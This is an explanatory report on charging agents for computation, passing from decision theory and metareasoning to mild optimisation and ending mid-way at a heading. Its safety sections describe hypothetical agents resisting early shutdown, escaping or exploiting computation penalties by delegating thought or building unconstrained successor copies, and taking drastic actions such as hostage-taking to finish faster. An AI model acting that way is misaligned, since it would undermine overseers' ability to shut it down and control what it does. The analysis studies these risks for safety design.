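# Agents that pay for computation: do computation costs in the objective favour simple policies?

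## What it means to charge an agent for computation

Decision theory studies how an agent should choose when it does not know how things will turn out. In the standard version, the agent assigns a probability to each possible state of the world and a utility (a number for how good things are) to each outcome, then takes the action with the highest expected utility. Finding that action can take a lot of computation, which the standard version treats as free.

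A computation cost subtracts an amount from the agent's objective for the time, memory or other computing resource that the agent uses, so extra computation is worthwhile only if it improves the decision by more than that amount. Economists, philosophers and computer scientists have worked with such costs for decades, often to explain why people behave so differently from ideal maximisers. A designer can also include a computation cost in an artificial agent's objective, in the hope that the agent will settle on simple policies and that people will be able to check these more easily than complicated ones. Whether either happens depends on the details of the cost.

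### The objective

The philosopher Thomas Icard (2023), in *Resource Rationality*, writes the value of running a program as its performance at the task minus what it costs to run. Performance and cost usually come in different units, dollars and processor-seconds for instance, so the formula needs a conversion factor:

U − λC

Here U is the expected task utility, C is the expected computation, and λ is the utility deducted per unit of computation. At λ = 0 the objective is ordinary expected utility. As λ grows, the agent gives up more performance to save computation, until its best option is one that uses the least computation.

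A policy is a rule that gives an action for every situation the agent may meet, and many different programs can carry out the same policy. U depends only on the policy, while C depends on the program. A charge for computation may therefore do no more than replace a slow program with a faster one that makes exactly the same choices. Or it may make a different policy optimal, one that does somewhat worse at the task but lowers C by more than it lowers U.

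Icard justifies charging for computation by its opportunity cost. An agent that spends time on one problem cannot spend it on another, and λ represents the value of those forgone uses. If somebody could list every other use of the processor, a separate charge would be redundant, because those uses would already be options in the decision problem. But nearly everything takes time and energy, so no such list is available, and a fixed price per unit is used instead. Icard treats the fixed price as an idealisation that is tolerable for modest amounts of a resource.

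### Why ordinary theory has no such term

The omission follows from how the theory describes an agent. The theory assigns utility to a state of the world together with an action, regardless of how the agent chose the action. It also requires the agent's probabilities to respect logic, so every mathematical truth has probability 1 from the start. In 1950, the statistician I. J. Good illustrated how odd this is with a bet on the millionth digit of π. As Icard retells it, the theory says a rational person must stake any amount on the correct digit, even though most people don't know what it is. An agent that fit the theory would already know the digit, so it would gain nothing by calculating it.

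Halpern, Pass and Seeman (2018) give another case in *Decision Theory with Resource-Bounded Agents*. Learning a secret number between 1 and 1,000 is worth a million dollars, and the number is locked in a safe whose combination is 40 binary digits long. The usual calculation of the value of information puts the worth of the combination's first 20 digits at zero, because learning them leaves the probability of each secret number at one in a thousand. But those digits cut the number of combinations left to try from about a trillion to about a million, so anyone trying to open the safe would pay for them.

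Halpern and colleagues trace the idea of accounting for computation to Good and to Herbert Simon. In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), Simon proposed that some of what economists call an agent's environment "may lie, in part, within the skin of the biological organism". Limits on computing capacity are then among the givens of the decision problem. Simon wrote mostly about limits, but he also observed that when gathering information has a cost, the agent must decide how much to gather. A related principle, associated with Good, is that a rational agent never turns down free information. Wheeler's *Less Is More for Bayesians, Too* describes the usual defence of this principle, which is that apparent exceptions involve a hidden cost of learning, and that once this cost is counted, the agent faces an ordinary trade-off between the quality of a choice and the cost of making it.

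### A price or a budget

In the 1980s, game theorists developed two models of charging for computation. Both use finite automata, simple machines that choose each move based on their internal state and change state in response to the opponent's moves. Rubinstein (1986), in *Finite Automata Play the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, charges each player a small fee for every state in the automaton that plays for them. Neyman's *Cooperation, Repetition, and Automata* instead limits the automaton's size and charges nothing within that limit.

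A fixed limit like Neyman's is a computation budget, and it can lead to different choices than a price on the same resource. Suppose one program earns 10 dollars in 100 steps and another earns 10.50 dollars in 1,000 steps. With a budget of 1,000 steps, the agent chooses the slower program because unused steps are worth nothing to it. At a price of a tenth of a cent per step, the faster program nets 9.90 dollars and the slower one 9.50, so the agent chooses the faster one. Unlike a budget, a price gives the agent a reason to stop before the limit when further steps would cost more than they add to its earnings.

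One example in Halpern and colleagues' paper charges nothing for a computation that finishes within 2^20 steps (about a million) and 10 for anything longer, which equals the reward for a right answer. Formally this is a price, but it works as a deadline. At the other extreme, Rubinstein makes the charge infinitesimal, so players care about their payoff first and use the number of states only to choose between machines with equal payoffs. Players therefore never accept a lower payoff for a simpler machine, and Rubinstein says that a model with a real trade-off would be more natural.

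### What the charge can count

C could be running time, memory, program size, or the number of random bits the program uses. Halpern and Pass (2014), in *Algorithmic Rationality*, allow all of these in a general model of games between players who choose machines. Running time and memory vary with the input, since a program may halt at once on one question and run for hours on the next, but program size is fixed. Likewise, in Rubinstein's model, a state adds to the player's charge whether or not play ever reaches it. Halpern and colleagues also consider a charge for each bit of evidence the agent reads, under which the agent stops reading after a certain number of signals.

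These measures can conflict, so charging an agent for computation is not well defined until the measure is specified. For example, a huge table of stored answers may be quick to consult but takes a lot of storage, so an agent penalised for running time may favour it, while an agent penalised for program size will avoid it.

Computation costs can also explain too much, because, as Halpern and Pass point out, any computable strategy is optimal if the cost of all the others is high enough. A claim that some behaviour is the best response to computation costs therefore has content only if there are independent grounds for the choice of C. Icard notes that a single conversion factor for all programs helps, because nobody can then adjust the cost of each program separately to get the desired answer.

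### The primality game

Halpern and Pass open their paper with a one-player game. The player receives a random odd number that is n bits (binary digits) long and can either say whether it is prime or decline to answer. A right answer earns 2 dollars, a wrong one loses 1,000 dollars, and declining earns 1 dollar.

If computation is free, the player should always work out the answer, however long the number is. If computation has a price, a program that tests the number and answers correctly nets 2 − λC dollars, compared with 1 dollar for declining, so testing is better only when its cost, λC, is under 1 dollar. Longer numbers take longer to test, so at some length the cost exceeds 1 dollar and declining becomes better than a full test.

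Halpern and Pass also give a version with specific costs. The numbers are about 100 bits long. A program is free if it runs for less than two units of time and costs 2 if it runs longer. Printing a fixed answer takes one unit, and testing for primality takes more than two. A full test therefore nets nothing, and the best program declines every time without looking at the number.

Declining is not the only answer that needs no computation, however. The player could also say "composite" to everything. How good that is depends on how rare primes are, and what follows is a derivation made here from the prime number theorem, added to Halpern and Pass's example. The theorem states that near a large number x roughly one integer in ln x is prime, where ln is the natural logarithm. All even numbers above 2 are composite, so among odd numbers the share is about 2/ln x. For an n-bit number ln x is close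 to n ln 2, or 0.693n, which gives a probability of being prime of

p ≈ 2 / (n ln 2) ≈ 2.885 / n

The constant answer "composite" earns 2 with probability 1 − p and loses 1,000 with probability p:

2(1 − p) − 1,000p = 2 − 1,002p

About one in 35 random odd 100-bit numbers is prime, so a player who always says "composite" loses about $27 on average. At 1,000 bits the average loss is still about 90 cents. Always saying "composite" beats declining and taking the certain dollar once p, the probability that the number is prime, falls below 1/1,002. This happens at n ≈ 2 × 1,002 / ln 2 ≈ 2,891 bits (some 870 decimal digits), and the strategy needs almost no computation. At 10,000 bits it earns about $1.71 on average.

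The same formula gives an upper limit on the value of a test. Perfect play earns 2 dollars, so above the threshold no amount of computing can improve on answering "composite" by more than 1,002p, which is about 2,890/n dollars, or 29 cents at 10,000 bits and 3 cents at 100,000. This maximum gain shrinks as the number gets longer, even though testing takes no less work. For any positive price per step, there is therefore a length beyond which even one more step of computation costs more than it can earn.

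Below the threshold, the agent can also use partial tests. Halpern and colleagues mention "quick-and-dirty" programs that settle the easy inputs and decline the rest, and in this game such a program can be very cheap. A third of all odd numbers are divisible by 3, so a player who divides by 3, says "composite" if there is no remainder and declines otherwise earns $1.33 on average, minus the price of one division. This beats always declining at any length where the division costs less than 33 cents, and always saying "composite" overtakes it only at around 4,300 bits. With a smooth price per step, the agent therefore has a range of partial tests between full testing and giving up. In the 100-bit version, the cost instead jumps from 0 to 2, which rules out such programs if one division already takes two units.

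At the far end of the range, though, the good policy that takes the least computation ignores its input. A player who says "composite" to every 3,000-bit number is right more than 99.9 per cent of the time but learns nothing about any of them. This policy is as simple as possible, and it still loses 1,000 dollars whenever the number is prime.

### Choosing a policy and carrying it out

Somebody had to work out that "composite" is a good answer. The derivation above is short, but it relies on a theorem that took mathematicians most of the nineteenth century to prove, and C includes none of that work. The example illustrates the difference between deliberation, the computation an agent uses to choose a policy, and execution, the computation it uses to carry out that policy.

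Most of the formal models charge an agent only for running its strategy. Rubinstein states that he includes the cost to players of operating their rules but leaves out the cost of finding the best ones. Halpern and Pass also do not charge players for working out which machine is best. They assume that players know this from long experience or from analysis. Their framework could include this charge, for example as a fee for switching away from a recommended program.

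Halpern and colleagues note that if the player of the primality game may pick its program after seeing the number, the best choice is trivial. If the number is prime, a program that prints "prime" and halts is optimal, and if it is composite, a program that prints "not prime" is. Running either program takes almost no computation, and the player is not charged for the testing needed to choose the right one. To prevent this, the modeller can make the player choose before it sees the number, as Halpern and Pass do, or can represent the player's ignorance of mathematics directly. Halpern and colleagues do the latter, and their model has to include states of the world in which a composite number counts as prime.

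The relative importance of deliberation and execution costs depends on how often the agent uses the policy. If deliberation takes D units once and execution takes E units on each of N occasions, the charge per occasion is λ(D/N + E). An agent that acts once should not deliberate for long, but if it will act a million times, a long search for a rule that runs quickly can be worthwhile. The small amount of computation it then uses on each occasion is weak evidence of how much went into finding the rule.

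Charging an agent for deliberation can lead to a regress, because finding the policy that maximises U − λC also takes computation. If the agent must decide how much computation to use for that search, it faces another problem of the same form, and so on. Icard replies that the objective is a standard an outsider applies to the agent, and that the agent need not consult it. This stops the regress but doesn't explain how the agent came to run a good program.

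### Costs the agent values and costs that select it

An agent can have saving computation as one of its own goals. Alternatively, a process outside the agent that selects good programs, such as training or evolution, can favour programs that use less computation, whatever those programs value. Alignment writers often call this kind of bias towards fast programs a "speed prior".

*Finite automata play repeated prisoners dilemma with information* simulates this kind of selection with a genetic algorithm, which keeps and recombines the strategies that score best. The automata mostly defected against one another at first, but the population evolved towards cooperation. Cooperation broke down when the scoring penalised large machines and survived when it penalised frequent changes of state. Large automata left fewer copies under the size penalty, but the automata had no preferences about their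 own size in either case.

The two arrangements can produce the same computation-saving behaviour in familiar situations but different behaviour in new ones. An agent that values using little computation has a reason to look for savings in any situation, including savings its designer never thought of. A program that survived a penalty on computation used little of it where the penalty applied, but we cannot infer from this what it would do to save computation elsewhere. Training with such a penalty might also produce an agent that values using little computation for its own sake, but we cannot tell from the penalty alone whether it did.

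## When to stop thinking, and whether the cost makes an agent optimise mildly

An agent that maximises U − λC has to decide repeatedly whether to keep thinking or to act on what it has worked out so far. Computer scientists call reasoning about this choice metareasoning. Russell and Wefald (1991), in *Principles of Metareasoning*, treat each computation as an action whose value is the expected improvement in the agent's final decision minus the cost of the computation, which is chiefly the time it takes. The agent should keep thinking until no computation has a positive value, and then act.

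### The value of one more computation

*Reasoning About Beliefs and Actions Under Computational Resource Constraints* (Horvitz, 2013; first presented in 1987) divides this value into two parts. The object-related part is what the user gains from knowing more about the problem. The inference-related part is the loss caused by the computing, such as the harm a patient suffers while a doctor waits for a program's recommendation. Horvitz also counts a doctor's difficulty in understanding the recommendation as an inference-related loss, so a designer could in principle penalise a program for being opaque as well as for being slow. He lets the two parts interact in any way, and U − λC is the simple case in which the agent subtracts the second from the first.

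Horvitz, Cooper and Heckerman (1989), in *Reflection and Action Under Scarce Resources*, apply the stopping rule to a medical case. A 75-year-old woman in intensive care suddenly has trouble breathing. If she is in respiratory failure, she may go into cardiac arrest unless the doctors put her on a ventilator. But putting her on one unnecessarily may lead to a long hospital stay and a risk of pneumonia. The ventilator is the better choice when the probability of respiratory failure is above a threshold.

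A program calculates that probability from a network of 37 medical variables. It splits the calculation into 144 subproblems and narrows an upper and a lower bound on the answer as it solves them. Each subproblem takes 12 seconds, so the full calculation takes almost half an hour, but the gap between the bounds halves roughly every 36 seconds. Suppose the threshold is 0.3 and the bounds have closed to 0.5 and 0.75. The ventilator is the better choice at every probability in that range, so the rest of the calculation cannot change the decision and would have no value even if it took no time. Since delay may harm the patient, the program should stop and recommend the ventilator. In tests on the network, Horvitz and colleagues found that the estimate could cross the threshold well before the program finished.

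An agent that follows this rule doesn't try to learn as much as possible. Tuisov (2026), in *Search as Computation Allocation*, proves that choosing the most informative computation can be arbitrarily worse than choosing the most valuable one. The proof uses two unknown bits, and the figures here are only an illustration. The first bit is a fair coin flip, and a wrong guess about it costs 1 cent. The second is 1 a tenth of the time, and a wrong guess costs a dollar. Looking up the first bit yields more information (1 bit against 0.47), but it saves half a cent on average, while looking up the second saves 10 cents. Such an agent will therefore leave many things unknown, including some it could find out with little computation.

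### Stopping under a budget and under a price

Tuisov writes the stopping problem as a Bellman equation, which defines the value of a situation in terms of the situations that can follow it. Let H be the record of everything the agent has computed so far. Let R(H) be the expected loss if the agent stops now and takes the decision that looks best given H. (A loss is a utility with the sign reversed, so lower is better.) Each further computation k uses τ(k) units of the resource. With b units left in its budget, the lowest expected loss the agent can achieve is

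V_b(H) = min { R(H), min_k E[ V_{b − τ(k)}(H + k) ] }

Here k ranges over the computations that fit within the budget, those with τ(k) ≤ b, and H + k is the record with the result of k added. The first term is the loss from stopping. The second is the loss from running the best computation and then using the remaining budget, b − τ(k), as well as possible. When no computation fits within the budget, V_b(H) is R(H), and the other values are found by working backwards from there.

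If computation has a price λ instead of a limit, the equation becomes

V(H) = min { R(H), min_k ( λτ(k) + E[ V(H + k) ] ) }

As before, only the computation cost gives the agent a reason to stop while it can still compute. It stops exactly when, for every k, the cost of k plus the expected loss afterwards is at least R(H).

Many practical systems simplify the calculation by assuming that the agent will stop right after the next computation. This shortcut can end the search too early. Horsch and Poole (2013), in *Estimating the Value of Computation in Flexible Information Refinement*, give the example of a quantity that depends on whether two variables are equal, so that neither variable is informative without the other. Suppose an agent wins a dollar for saying correctly whether two hidden coins show the same face, and it costs 10 cents to look at a coin. After one look the odds are still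 even, so the shortcut values the first look at minus 10 cents. The agent guesses without looking and earns 50 cents on average, when it could have earned 80 cents by looking at both coins. The fact that an agent stops early therefore doesn't show that more thinking would have been a waste.

### Deciding what to compute also takes computation

The full Bellman equation avoids this mistake, but Tuisov notes that solving it is generally as hard as solving the original problem. An agent that solved it before every step would use more computation deciding what to compute than it could save. Deciding first whether to solve it would only continue the regress that starts when the objective penalises deliberation.

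I. J. Good distinguished type I rationality, which ignores the cost of thinking, from type II, which takes it into account. In *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, Russell and Subramanian (1995) argue that type II rationality runs into the regress if it applies to one decision at a time. A type II chess player would make whichever calculations, of those that fit in the time limit, lead to the best move. But identifying those calculations may take far longer than the limit allows.

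In practice, designers end the regress with an approximation. Horvitz and Breese (1990), in *Ideal Partition of Resources for Metareasoning*, study how to divide time between planning a solution and carrying it out, and add a constant for the time spent working out the division. Horvitz and colleagues suggest doing the analysis in advance, while the computer is idle. Horsch and Poole fit a simple formula to 100 small decision problems and use it to predict the best achievable score on larger ones, which takes almost no computation. The prediction can be far off early in a search. On two maze problems where the best score was 1, the predictions were about 0.33 at first, and 1.07 and 1.08 after 30 steps of improvement. An agent that relied on the early predictions would have seen little reason to continue, although most of the gain was still ahead.

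Russell and Subramanian respond to the regress by changing what the theory judges. Instead of asking for the best action, or for the best sequence of computations behind each action, they ask for the best program. A machine M can run a certain set of programs, L_M. If V(l, M, E) is the expected utility when M runs program l in environment E, then the bounded-optimal program is

l_opt = argmax over l in L_M of V(l, M, E)

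A computer with eight megabytes of memory can hold 2^(2^26) different programs. Only a small share of them play legal chess, but at least one must have the best expected result under tournament rules. That program may or may not use metareasoning to choose its calculations. Metareasoning takes time on the same clock as the calculations themselves, so a program can lose on time by doing too much of either. No further level of metareasoning is needed, because the score already reflects the time spent on every step.

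The best program is easy to describe in simple environments. Russell and Subramanian give the example of a mail-sorting machine that can read addresses with any of several procedures, each with a running time t and an expected quality q. With a fixed deadline, the best program runs the highest-quality procedure that finishes in time. If the objective instead subtracts c for every second, the best program runs the procedure with the highest q − ct. The deadline and c correspond to the budget and the price from the previous section, applied to whole programs. When the next letter may arrive at any moment, the best program can be a sequence that starts with a quick, crude procedure and moves on to better ones, so that it has some answer ready whenever it has to act.

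As with Icard's answer to the regress, somebody still has to find a good program, and Russell and Subramanian say they cannot do this for chess. The definition also doesn't require the program to be simple. Russell and Subramanian agree with the philosopher Daniel Dennett that the best procedure "may be neither elegant nor illuminating".

### A maximiser that settles for good enough

In bounded optimality the utility function belongs to the designer, and the program need not represent it. Some alignment writers have proposed putting the computation cost into the agent's own objective, hoping that the agent will then pursue its task less extremely, which they call mild optimisation. *Mild optimization*, a reference page on the forum LessWrong, gives the example of an AI tasked with painting one car pink. A mild optimiser paints the car and stops, without searching through strange plans for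 one that raises its score in the twentieth decimal place. Extreme plans are a worry because a small error in the objective is most likely to matter in them.

Megan Kinniment argues in *Exploring Mild Behaviour in Embedded Agents* (2022) that a cost on thinking could make an agent optimise mildly. An embedded agent is part of the world that its objective describes, so the objective can refer to the agent's own thinking. She calls the argument rough and exploratory, and supports it with a small model of search.

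The agent looks for a strategy by drawing candidates at random. Each candidate's value is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, independently of the others, and the agent learns it on drawing the candidate. Each draw costs c. The agent can stop at any point and use the best strategy it has found, whose value we can call r. A draw worth u improves on r by u − r if u is larger, and otherwise by nothing. The expected improvement from one more draw is therefore

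∫ from r to 1 of (u − r) du = (1 − r)² / 2

The agent should stop when this is no greater than c, and solving for r gives

r ≥ 1 − √(2c)

Unlike in the coin example, the agent can decide whether to stop by looking only one draw ahead. The best value found so far never falls, so the expected improvement from another draw never rises, and so if the next draw isn't worth its cost, no later draw will be.

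When c = 0.02, the agent stops at the first strategy worth at least 1 − √0.04 = 0.8. A fifth of all strategies are that good, so it expects to make 5 draws. The strategy it accepts is worth 0.9 on average, and subtracting 0.1 for the draws leaves 0.8. If c is above 0.5, it exceeds the expected value of even the first draw, so the agent uses whatever default strategy it already has. If c is 0, the agent keeps drawing in pursuit of a strategy worth exactly 1.

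Satisficing, Herbert Simon's term, means searching until an option meets a preset standard and then taking it. Kinniment's agent behaves the same way, although it maximises expected utility throughout. Its standard of 0.8 follows from the cost of searching instead of being preset.

### How mild the search is

The model also lets us measure how mildly an agent optimises by comparing it with a quantilizer, which picks at random from the best few per cent of its options instead of taking the very best. The comparison is this report's own derivation. An agent that accepts the first random draw above a threshold is in effect picking at random from all the strategies above it. At c = 0.02, Kinniment's agent is therefore a quantilizer that picks from the top 20 per cent.

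This limits how dangerous the search can be. Suppose one strategy in a thousand does serious damage that the objective doesn't count. In the worst case, all of these strategies score above 0.8, and the agent picks one of them with probability 0.001/0.2, or 1 in 200, which is 5 times the rate in a single random draw. In general, if a share q of strategies is good enough to accept, the agent makes 1/q draws on average and can make any type of strategy at most 1/q times as likely as it is in a single random draw. The expected number of draws therefore measures how hard the agent optimises.

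That number depends on more than the cost of a draw. The two tests below are also this report's own derivations, and the first changes only the stakes. Suppose the task is worth 100 times as much, so that values run from 0 to 100, while a draw still costs 0.02. Relative to the new scale, a draw costs 0.0002. The threshold becomes 1 − √0.0004 = 0.98 of the maximum, the agent expects to make 50 draws, and the limit on harmful strategies rises from 5 times to 50 times. For a task worth S times as much, the expected number of draws is √(S/(2c)), so it grows with the square root of the stakes.

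A designer who sets the same penalty per unit of computation for all tasks would therefore get an agent that thinks little about minor tasks and thoroughly about important ones. This is efficient, since important decisions deserve more thought, but it is the opposite of what safety requires if important tasks are also the ones where an extreme plan could do the most damage. To keep the agent equally mild across tasks, the designer would have to raise the penalty in proportion to each task's value, which means knowing before the agent starts how much it can gain.

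The second test changes the distribution of values. Under a uniform distribution the best strategy is only twice as good as the average one, so there is little to find at the top. Suppose instead that the values have a heavy upper tail, so that a few strategies are worth many times the average. A standard example is a Pareto distribution in which the probability that a strategy is worth more than x is (0.25/x)², for x of at least 0.25. Its mean is 0.5, the same as before. The expected improvement from one more draw is now

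∫ from r to ∞ of (0.25/x)² dx = 0.0625 / r

At c = 0.02 the agent searches until it finds a strategy worth at least 3.125, more than six times the average. Only 0.64 per cent of strategies are that good, so it expects to make about 156 draws instead of 5. If the stakes rise by a factor of 100, the expected number of draws rises to about 1.56 million, because with this tail it grows with the square of the stakes. If the tail is so heavy that the mean is infinite, the expected gain from another draw exceeds any finite c, and the agent never stops.

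| Distribution of strategy values | Cost per draw | Stakes | Expected draws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform, mean 0.5 | 0.02 | 1 | 5 |
| Uniform, mean 0.5 | 0.02 | 100 | 50 |
| Pareto, mean 0.5 | 0.02 | 1 | about 156 |
| Pareto, mean 0.5 | 0.02 | 100 | about 1.56 million |

Heavy tails are a realistic worry because, if the objective contains a mistake, the plans that exploit it may score far higher than any that don't. One remedy is a bounded utility function. If all values lie between 0 and 1, a rational agent's expected search cost is never more than 1, so at a cost of 0.02 per draw it expects to make at most 50 draws, whatever the distribution. That limit is still ten times the expected number of draws in the uniform case.

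The model also assumes that the agent draws strategies blindly. A real agent can direct its search, and a better search method finds more per unit of computation, which has the same effect as lowering the penalty on computation. In the extreme case, the agent goes straight to the highest-scoring plan, and penalising computation does not make it choose a milder one. *Mild optimization* notes that at many points in an agent's reasoning, taking the top-ranked solution is just as easy as taking a random good one.

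Kinniment acknowledges that the effects on a real agent may be less simple and less safe than satisficing. She also expects that a real penalty would fall on execution as well as deliberation, because the two are hard to separate. The penalty would then change which strategies are best, and a designer could not adjust the mildness of the search independently. Raising the penalty until the agent is reliably mild also makes it less capable. A commenter on the forum post *Laziness in AI*, which suggests building AIs that prefer plans they can find quickly, objects that such an AI could not do anything particularly complex or clever.

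### Whether mildness can protect the penalty itself

Any real measure of computation is likely to have loopholes, such as getting another system to do the thinking. Kinniment expects using these loopholes to score very well, since it avoids the penalty. But she also suggests that even a poor penalty might make the agent somewhat less likely to exploit them. Until the agent finds a loophole, it is still penalised for thinking, so it tends to take the first acceptable action it finds. If most acceptable actions are harmless, that one probably will be too.

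The following rough calculation is also this report's own and uses figures from the search model. Suppose one strategy in a thousand is a loophole that scores above the threshold. At c = 0.02, the agent has a 0.5 per cent chance of choosing a loophole in each decision, and a 39 per cent chance of choosing at least one over 100 independent decisions. If the stakes are 100 times higher, these chances rise to 5 per cent and 99 per cent.

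Kinniment also points out that a constant chance of escape at each step adds up to near certainty in the long run. An agent that has fully escaped the penalty goes back to unrestrained maximising. Even a partial escape can make the next one more likely, because the agent searches harder for loopholes when thinking is penalised less. She warns that the change from mild to extreme behaviour could then be sudden and hard to predict. In her model, the penalty does offer protection, but it only delays extreme behaviour, and it is least effective for the long-running, high-stakes agents that most need it.

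### A charge for time instead of computation

Linda Linsefors made a related proposal in *Optimization Regularization through Time Penalty* (2019). Her agent maximises

U(T) − λT

where U is a bounded utility function that depends on the state of the world at a single time T. The agent chooses T itself, as part of its plan. A designer could set a fixed deadline instead, but would have to know in advance when further work stops being worthwhile. With a time penalty the agent works this out as it goes. The designer still gets an upper limit, because the agent will never plan to continue beyond

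T_max = (U_max − U_min) / λ

If U runs from 0 to 1 and each hour costs 0.01, the agent finishes within 100 hours.

Linsefors measures T in physical time rather than processor operations, so that it includes the time the agent spends acting as well as thinking. She expects penalising both to leave fewer loopholes. She also prefers time to more ambitious ways of limiting an agent's effect on the world, because those have to specify which of countless possible changes matter, while time is a single quantity that doesn't depend on human values.

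The most concrete of several objections from commenters on the post is that a penalty on time rewards haste. Suppose the agent has to get a widget built and the normal order takes three weeks. At 0.01 per hour, waiting that long incurs a penalty of about 5, while the widget is worth at most 1, so the agent won't wait, however harmless waiting is. The commenter who raised the objection imagines an agent that takes the world hostage so that the factory will work without a break, or that uses toxic nanotechnology because it is faster. A penalty on computation alone would not have this effect, since an agent can wait for a delivery without thinking. If only time is penalised, the agent also has a reason to use more processors at once, because they save time and the extra computation adds no penalty.

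Another commenter observed that the agent still picks the best combination of plan and T, so nothing in the formula makes the choice mild. This criticism is fair if the formula describes an ideal agent that has already compared every plan. The penalty can shorten the comparison only if comparison time counts towards T and the agent can control it. Linsefors does measure T from the start of the optimisation, but the commenter doubted that the agent would have much control over how long the comparison takes. The choice of λ also matters, because a large enough λ makes the AI "safe and useless", according to one reply.

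Linsefors herself raises the problem of what happens after T. The objective is then silent, and she does not want a powerful optimiser running without a goal. If the agent is unsure whether T has passed, it will keep acting for the sake of the cases in which it hasn't, even as those become very unlikely. She therefore adds a term for the probability that the AI is off at time T:

U(T) − λT + P(the AI is off at time T)

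She found no objective definition of "off" that also covers any other agents the AI may have created. Her best attempt is to ask whether a person from the start of the project, shown the world at time T, would agree that the AI and all its successors are off. She would also have that person judge whether the world is at least roughly as well off as before. Both versions lose some of the simplicity that made time attractive.

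### Switching off when the work is done

Kinniment suggests that a price on computation might lead an agent to switch itself off without a separate reward for shutting down. In her example, an agent has a fixed period to solve a series of increasingly difficult puzzles and can go back to check its answers. At some point, further checking costs more than it can add to the score. The agent's best plan is then to use as little computation as possible for the rest of the period, which could include shutting down. If the puzzles are hard enough or the price is high enough, its best plan is to give up at the start.

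A limited goal has this effect only if further steps have a cost. *Mild optimization* considers an AI whose utility is 1 if at least one car is pink and 0 otherwise. Without a cost, the AI still has a reason to go to extremes, because a 0.9999 probability of success is better than 0.999. With a cost, an AI that has reached 0.999 stops once any further step would cost more than 0.001, the most that further improvement could add to expected utility. As in the search model, the stopping point depends on the stakes. If the pink car is worth 1,000 units instead of 1, the last thousandth of probability is worth a whole unit.

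An agent that switches off when it has finished may still resist being switched off earlier. The search model gives the size of this incentive, again by this report's own calculation. At c = 0.02, an agent whose best strategy so far is worth 0.5 can expect a net value of 0.8 if it keeps searching. Interrupting it would lose it 0.3, equal to the computation cost of 15 draws, so it would gain from preventing the interruption if doing so used up less than 0.3. The computation cost limits how much effort the agent will put into resistance, but gives it no reason to accept an early shutdown unless the remaining work is worth less than the computation it needs.

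### Whether the agent would stay mild

*Mild optimization* argues that a satisficer might not stay mild if it can modify itself or build successors. If its rule is to take any plan that reaches an expected utility of 0.95, turning itself into a maximiser is acceptable, because a maximiser will also reach 0.95. The satisficer has no reason to prefer this plan, but its rule allows it. The page calls satisficing reflectively consistent, since a satisficer can approve of remaining one, but not reflectively stable, since it can equally approve of becoming something else. A quantilizer is less exposed to this problem because it is not indifferent between staying as it is and becoming a maximiser.

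Kinniment thinks that her agent might be reflectively stable by default. It is already a maximiser, and its mildness is the best response to the cost of searching. Replacing its stopping rule with an exhaustive search would give it a better strategy but a lower total after search costs, so the change would be a mistake by its own standard. At c = 0.02, for example, an agent that committed to 50 draws would find a strategy worth about 0.98, but the search would cost 1, leaving a total slightly below zero. With its usual stopping rule, it expects a total of 0.8.

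The argument shows that the agent has no reason to search harder while the penalty on computation stays in place, but it doesn't show that the agent has a reason to keep the penalty. One commenter on Kinniment's post asked whether the agent would build a copy of itself without the constraint, because wanting to think efficiently is not the same as wanting its successors to do so. She replied that her argument about self-protection was meant to address such loopholes. But that argument shows only that the agent is less likely to come across the copy among its candidate plans. If it does, and the objective doesn't count the copy's computation, the agent will judge the plan excellent. Unlike the satisficer in the previous example, which is indifferent to becoming a maximiser, this agent would prefer it.

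Other designs are intended to avoid the problem by not maximising anything. *Aspiration-based non-maximizing AI agent designs*, for instance, describes algorithms for making the expected value of some variable equal a given target. Mildness is then part of the goal and does not depend on computation costs.

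## Which kind of simplicity a computation cost favours

In Kinniment's search model, the penalty on thinking determines how long an agent looks for a strategy, but every strategy is equally easy to carry out once found. Real policies differ in running time, memory use and the length of the program needed to express them. A penalty on any one of these gives the agent a reason to prefer policies that are simple in that sense, which are sometimes more complex in the others.

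### When computation is free

Occam's razor, the advice to prefer simple explanations, has a standard justification in probability theory. The probabilities of all hypotheses must add up to 1, so an agent that considers infinitely many hypotheses cannot give them all the same positive probability. The number of short descriptions is also limited, so the agent does best to give these to the hypotheses it finds most probable.

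Abram Demski, who works on the theory of agents, has asked whether there is a similar argument for simple policies. Options do not share a fixed total of expected utility, so if an agent learns that one option is better than it thought, the others need not become worse. Expected utility also depends only on what the agent does. A table that lists an action for every possible observation has the same expected utility as a simple rule that produces the same actions, so an agent whose objective includes no computation cost has no reason to prefer the rule.

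One reply, from Vanessa Kosoy, is that simple beliefs lead to simple policies. Imagine an agent that picks a hypothesis about its environment at random, in proportion to how probable it thinks each one is, and then follows the best policy for that hypothesis. If it considers simple hypotheses more probable, it will usually pick a simple one. Let K(M) be the description length of hypothesis M, and let π* be the optimal policy if M is true. Then

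K(π*) ≤ K(M) + c

where the constant c is the length of a general instruction to find the optimal policy. A simple hypothesis therefore always has an optimal policy with a short description.

This guarantees little in practice, as chess shows. The rules fit on a few pages, so perfect play has a short description too: follow every possible continuation to the end of the game and choose the move that turns out best. No computer could finish that search. Kosoy notes that the best policy can be intractable even when the environment is easy to compute. The inequality also sets only an upper limit. Hernández-Orallo (2013) observes in *Complexity distribution of agent policies* that a very complex environment may still be easy if a very simple policy earns high rewards in it. Both points concern the length of the policy's description, not how long it takes to run.

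Another argument for simplicity is that agents usually have to estimate how good a policy is from limited experience, so the policy with the highest estimate is likely to be a lucky one. Suppose 10 equally good policies get one trial each, and the results vary with a standard deviation of 1. On average, the best result will be about 1.5 above the true value. With 1,000 policies, it will be about 3.2 above. There are far more complicated policies than simple ones, so an agent that considers them all is more easily misled, and it can do better by penalising complicated policies. This is a good reason to favour simplicity when experience is limited, but with enough trials the luck averages out, and a complicated policy that really is better keeps its advantage.

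Engineering practice only partly supports the argument. Engineers who train neural networks to make predictions often penalise large weights, which keeps the networks simple. In reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from rewards, three well-known algorithms (A3C, PPO and SAC) instead give the policy a bonus for being unpredictable. This encourages the agent to vary its actions but does not make the policy internally simple.

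An agent can also plan by inference. It treats its future actions as unknowns, assumes that things will go well, and works out which actions would make that likely. If its prior probabilities favour simple patterns, the actions it infers will tend to be simple too. Demski agrees that this follows but regards the bias as almost a bug, because the preference for simple policies is assumed without any explanation of what it is good for.

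The remaining reply is that an agent would never find the complicated policies anyway. If a problem has only complicated solutions, it is probably too hard for us, so we lose nothing by assuming that a simple solution exists. Similarly, someone who has lost a key at night may as well look under the lamppost, because that is the only place they could find it. This gives an agent a reason to try simple policies first, but not to discard a complicated policy it already has.

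Once the objective penalises computation, the table and the elegant rule are no longer equally good, and which is better depends on what the penalty applies to.

### One policy, three programs
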